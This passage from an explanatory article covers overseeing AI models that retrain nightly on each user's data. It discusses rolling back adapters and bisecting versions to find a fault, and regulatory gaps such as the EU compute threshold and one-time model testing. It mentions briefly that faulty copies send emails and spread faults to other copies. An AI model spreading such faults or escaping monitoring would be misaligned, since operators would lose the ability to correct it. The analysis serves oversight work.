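Rollback restores an earlier version of the adapter, so it loses less. The adapters that Sui and colleagues compared against took about 8.4 megabytes per user, so storing thirty nightly versions for a million users would take about 250 terabytes. To find the night a fault appeared, the operator can test the middle version, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on. Five tests are enough for thirty versions if the fault persisted once it appeared and the test reliably detects it.

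If the operator resets a user's adapter and then trains a new one from the same base model on the same messages, the same fault will probably return. Avoiding this requires leaving out whatever caused the fault, which is possible only if the operator logged what each run trained on. The cause is easier to find in designs that extract readable statements before training, because a person can read through the list of statements from one night's training.

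A reset also doesn't reverse effects the copy has already had elsewhere. It doesn't recall an email the copy sent, delete a note it left in a shared folder, or undo training that has already passed the fault to other copies or to the next base model.

### Rules on modified models

The Oxford Martin essay argues that current AI rules, including the European Union's, assume a clear line between development and use. Model cards, in which developers report a model's test results, describe one version at one time. According to Chan, the EU's AI Act and the US government's risk management framework require or recommend them. A card for the base model would remain accurate, but few people would be using the model in its original form.

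As a rough criterion, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models hold a company that modifies someone else's model responsible as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The smallest models that the guidelines normally treat as general-purpose took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, so the threshold for them is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The graphics card in the nightly-adapter study performs at most about $10^{14}$ operations a second, so an 8.2-hour run uses no more than $3 \times 10^{18}$. At that rate, one user would need about thirty years of nightly runs to reach the threshold, but a million users would together pass it in a single night. Whether a company crosses the threshold could therefore depend on whether a regulator counts its users' runs separately.

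The computation used to adapt a model is a poor guide to risk, because short training runs have changed models' dispositions with a negligible fraction of the computation used in the original training.

Developers' own testing has a similar gap. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the usual practice as testing the version due for release, along with some fine-tuned versions and some without safety measures. This covers users who fine-tune the model on purpose, but not a product that routinely updates itself for every user.

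The Oxford Martin essay proposes several remedies besides drift limits. Developers would log what a model learned after release, which would help accident investigators decide whether a fault came from the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two. Developers would also keep the parts that implement safety separate from the parts that learn. Regulators would monitor the model's behaviour continuously instead of approving it once. The essay acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. They also depend on an operator that holds the adapters, so they would not cover someone who trains a personal adapter at home with public code.
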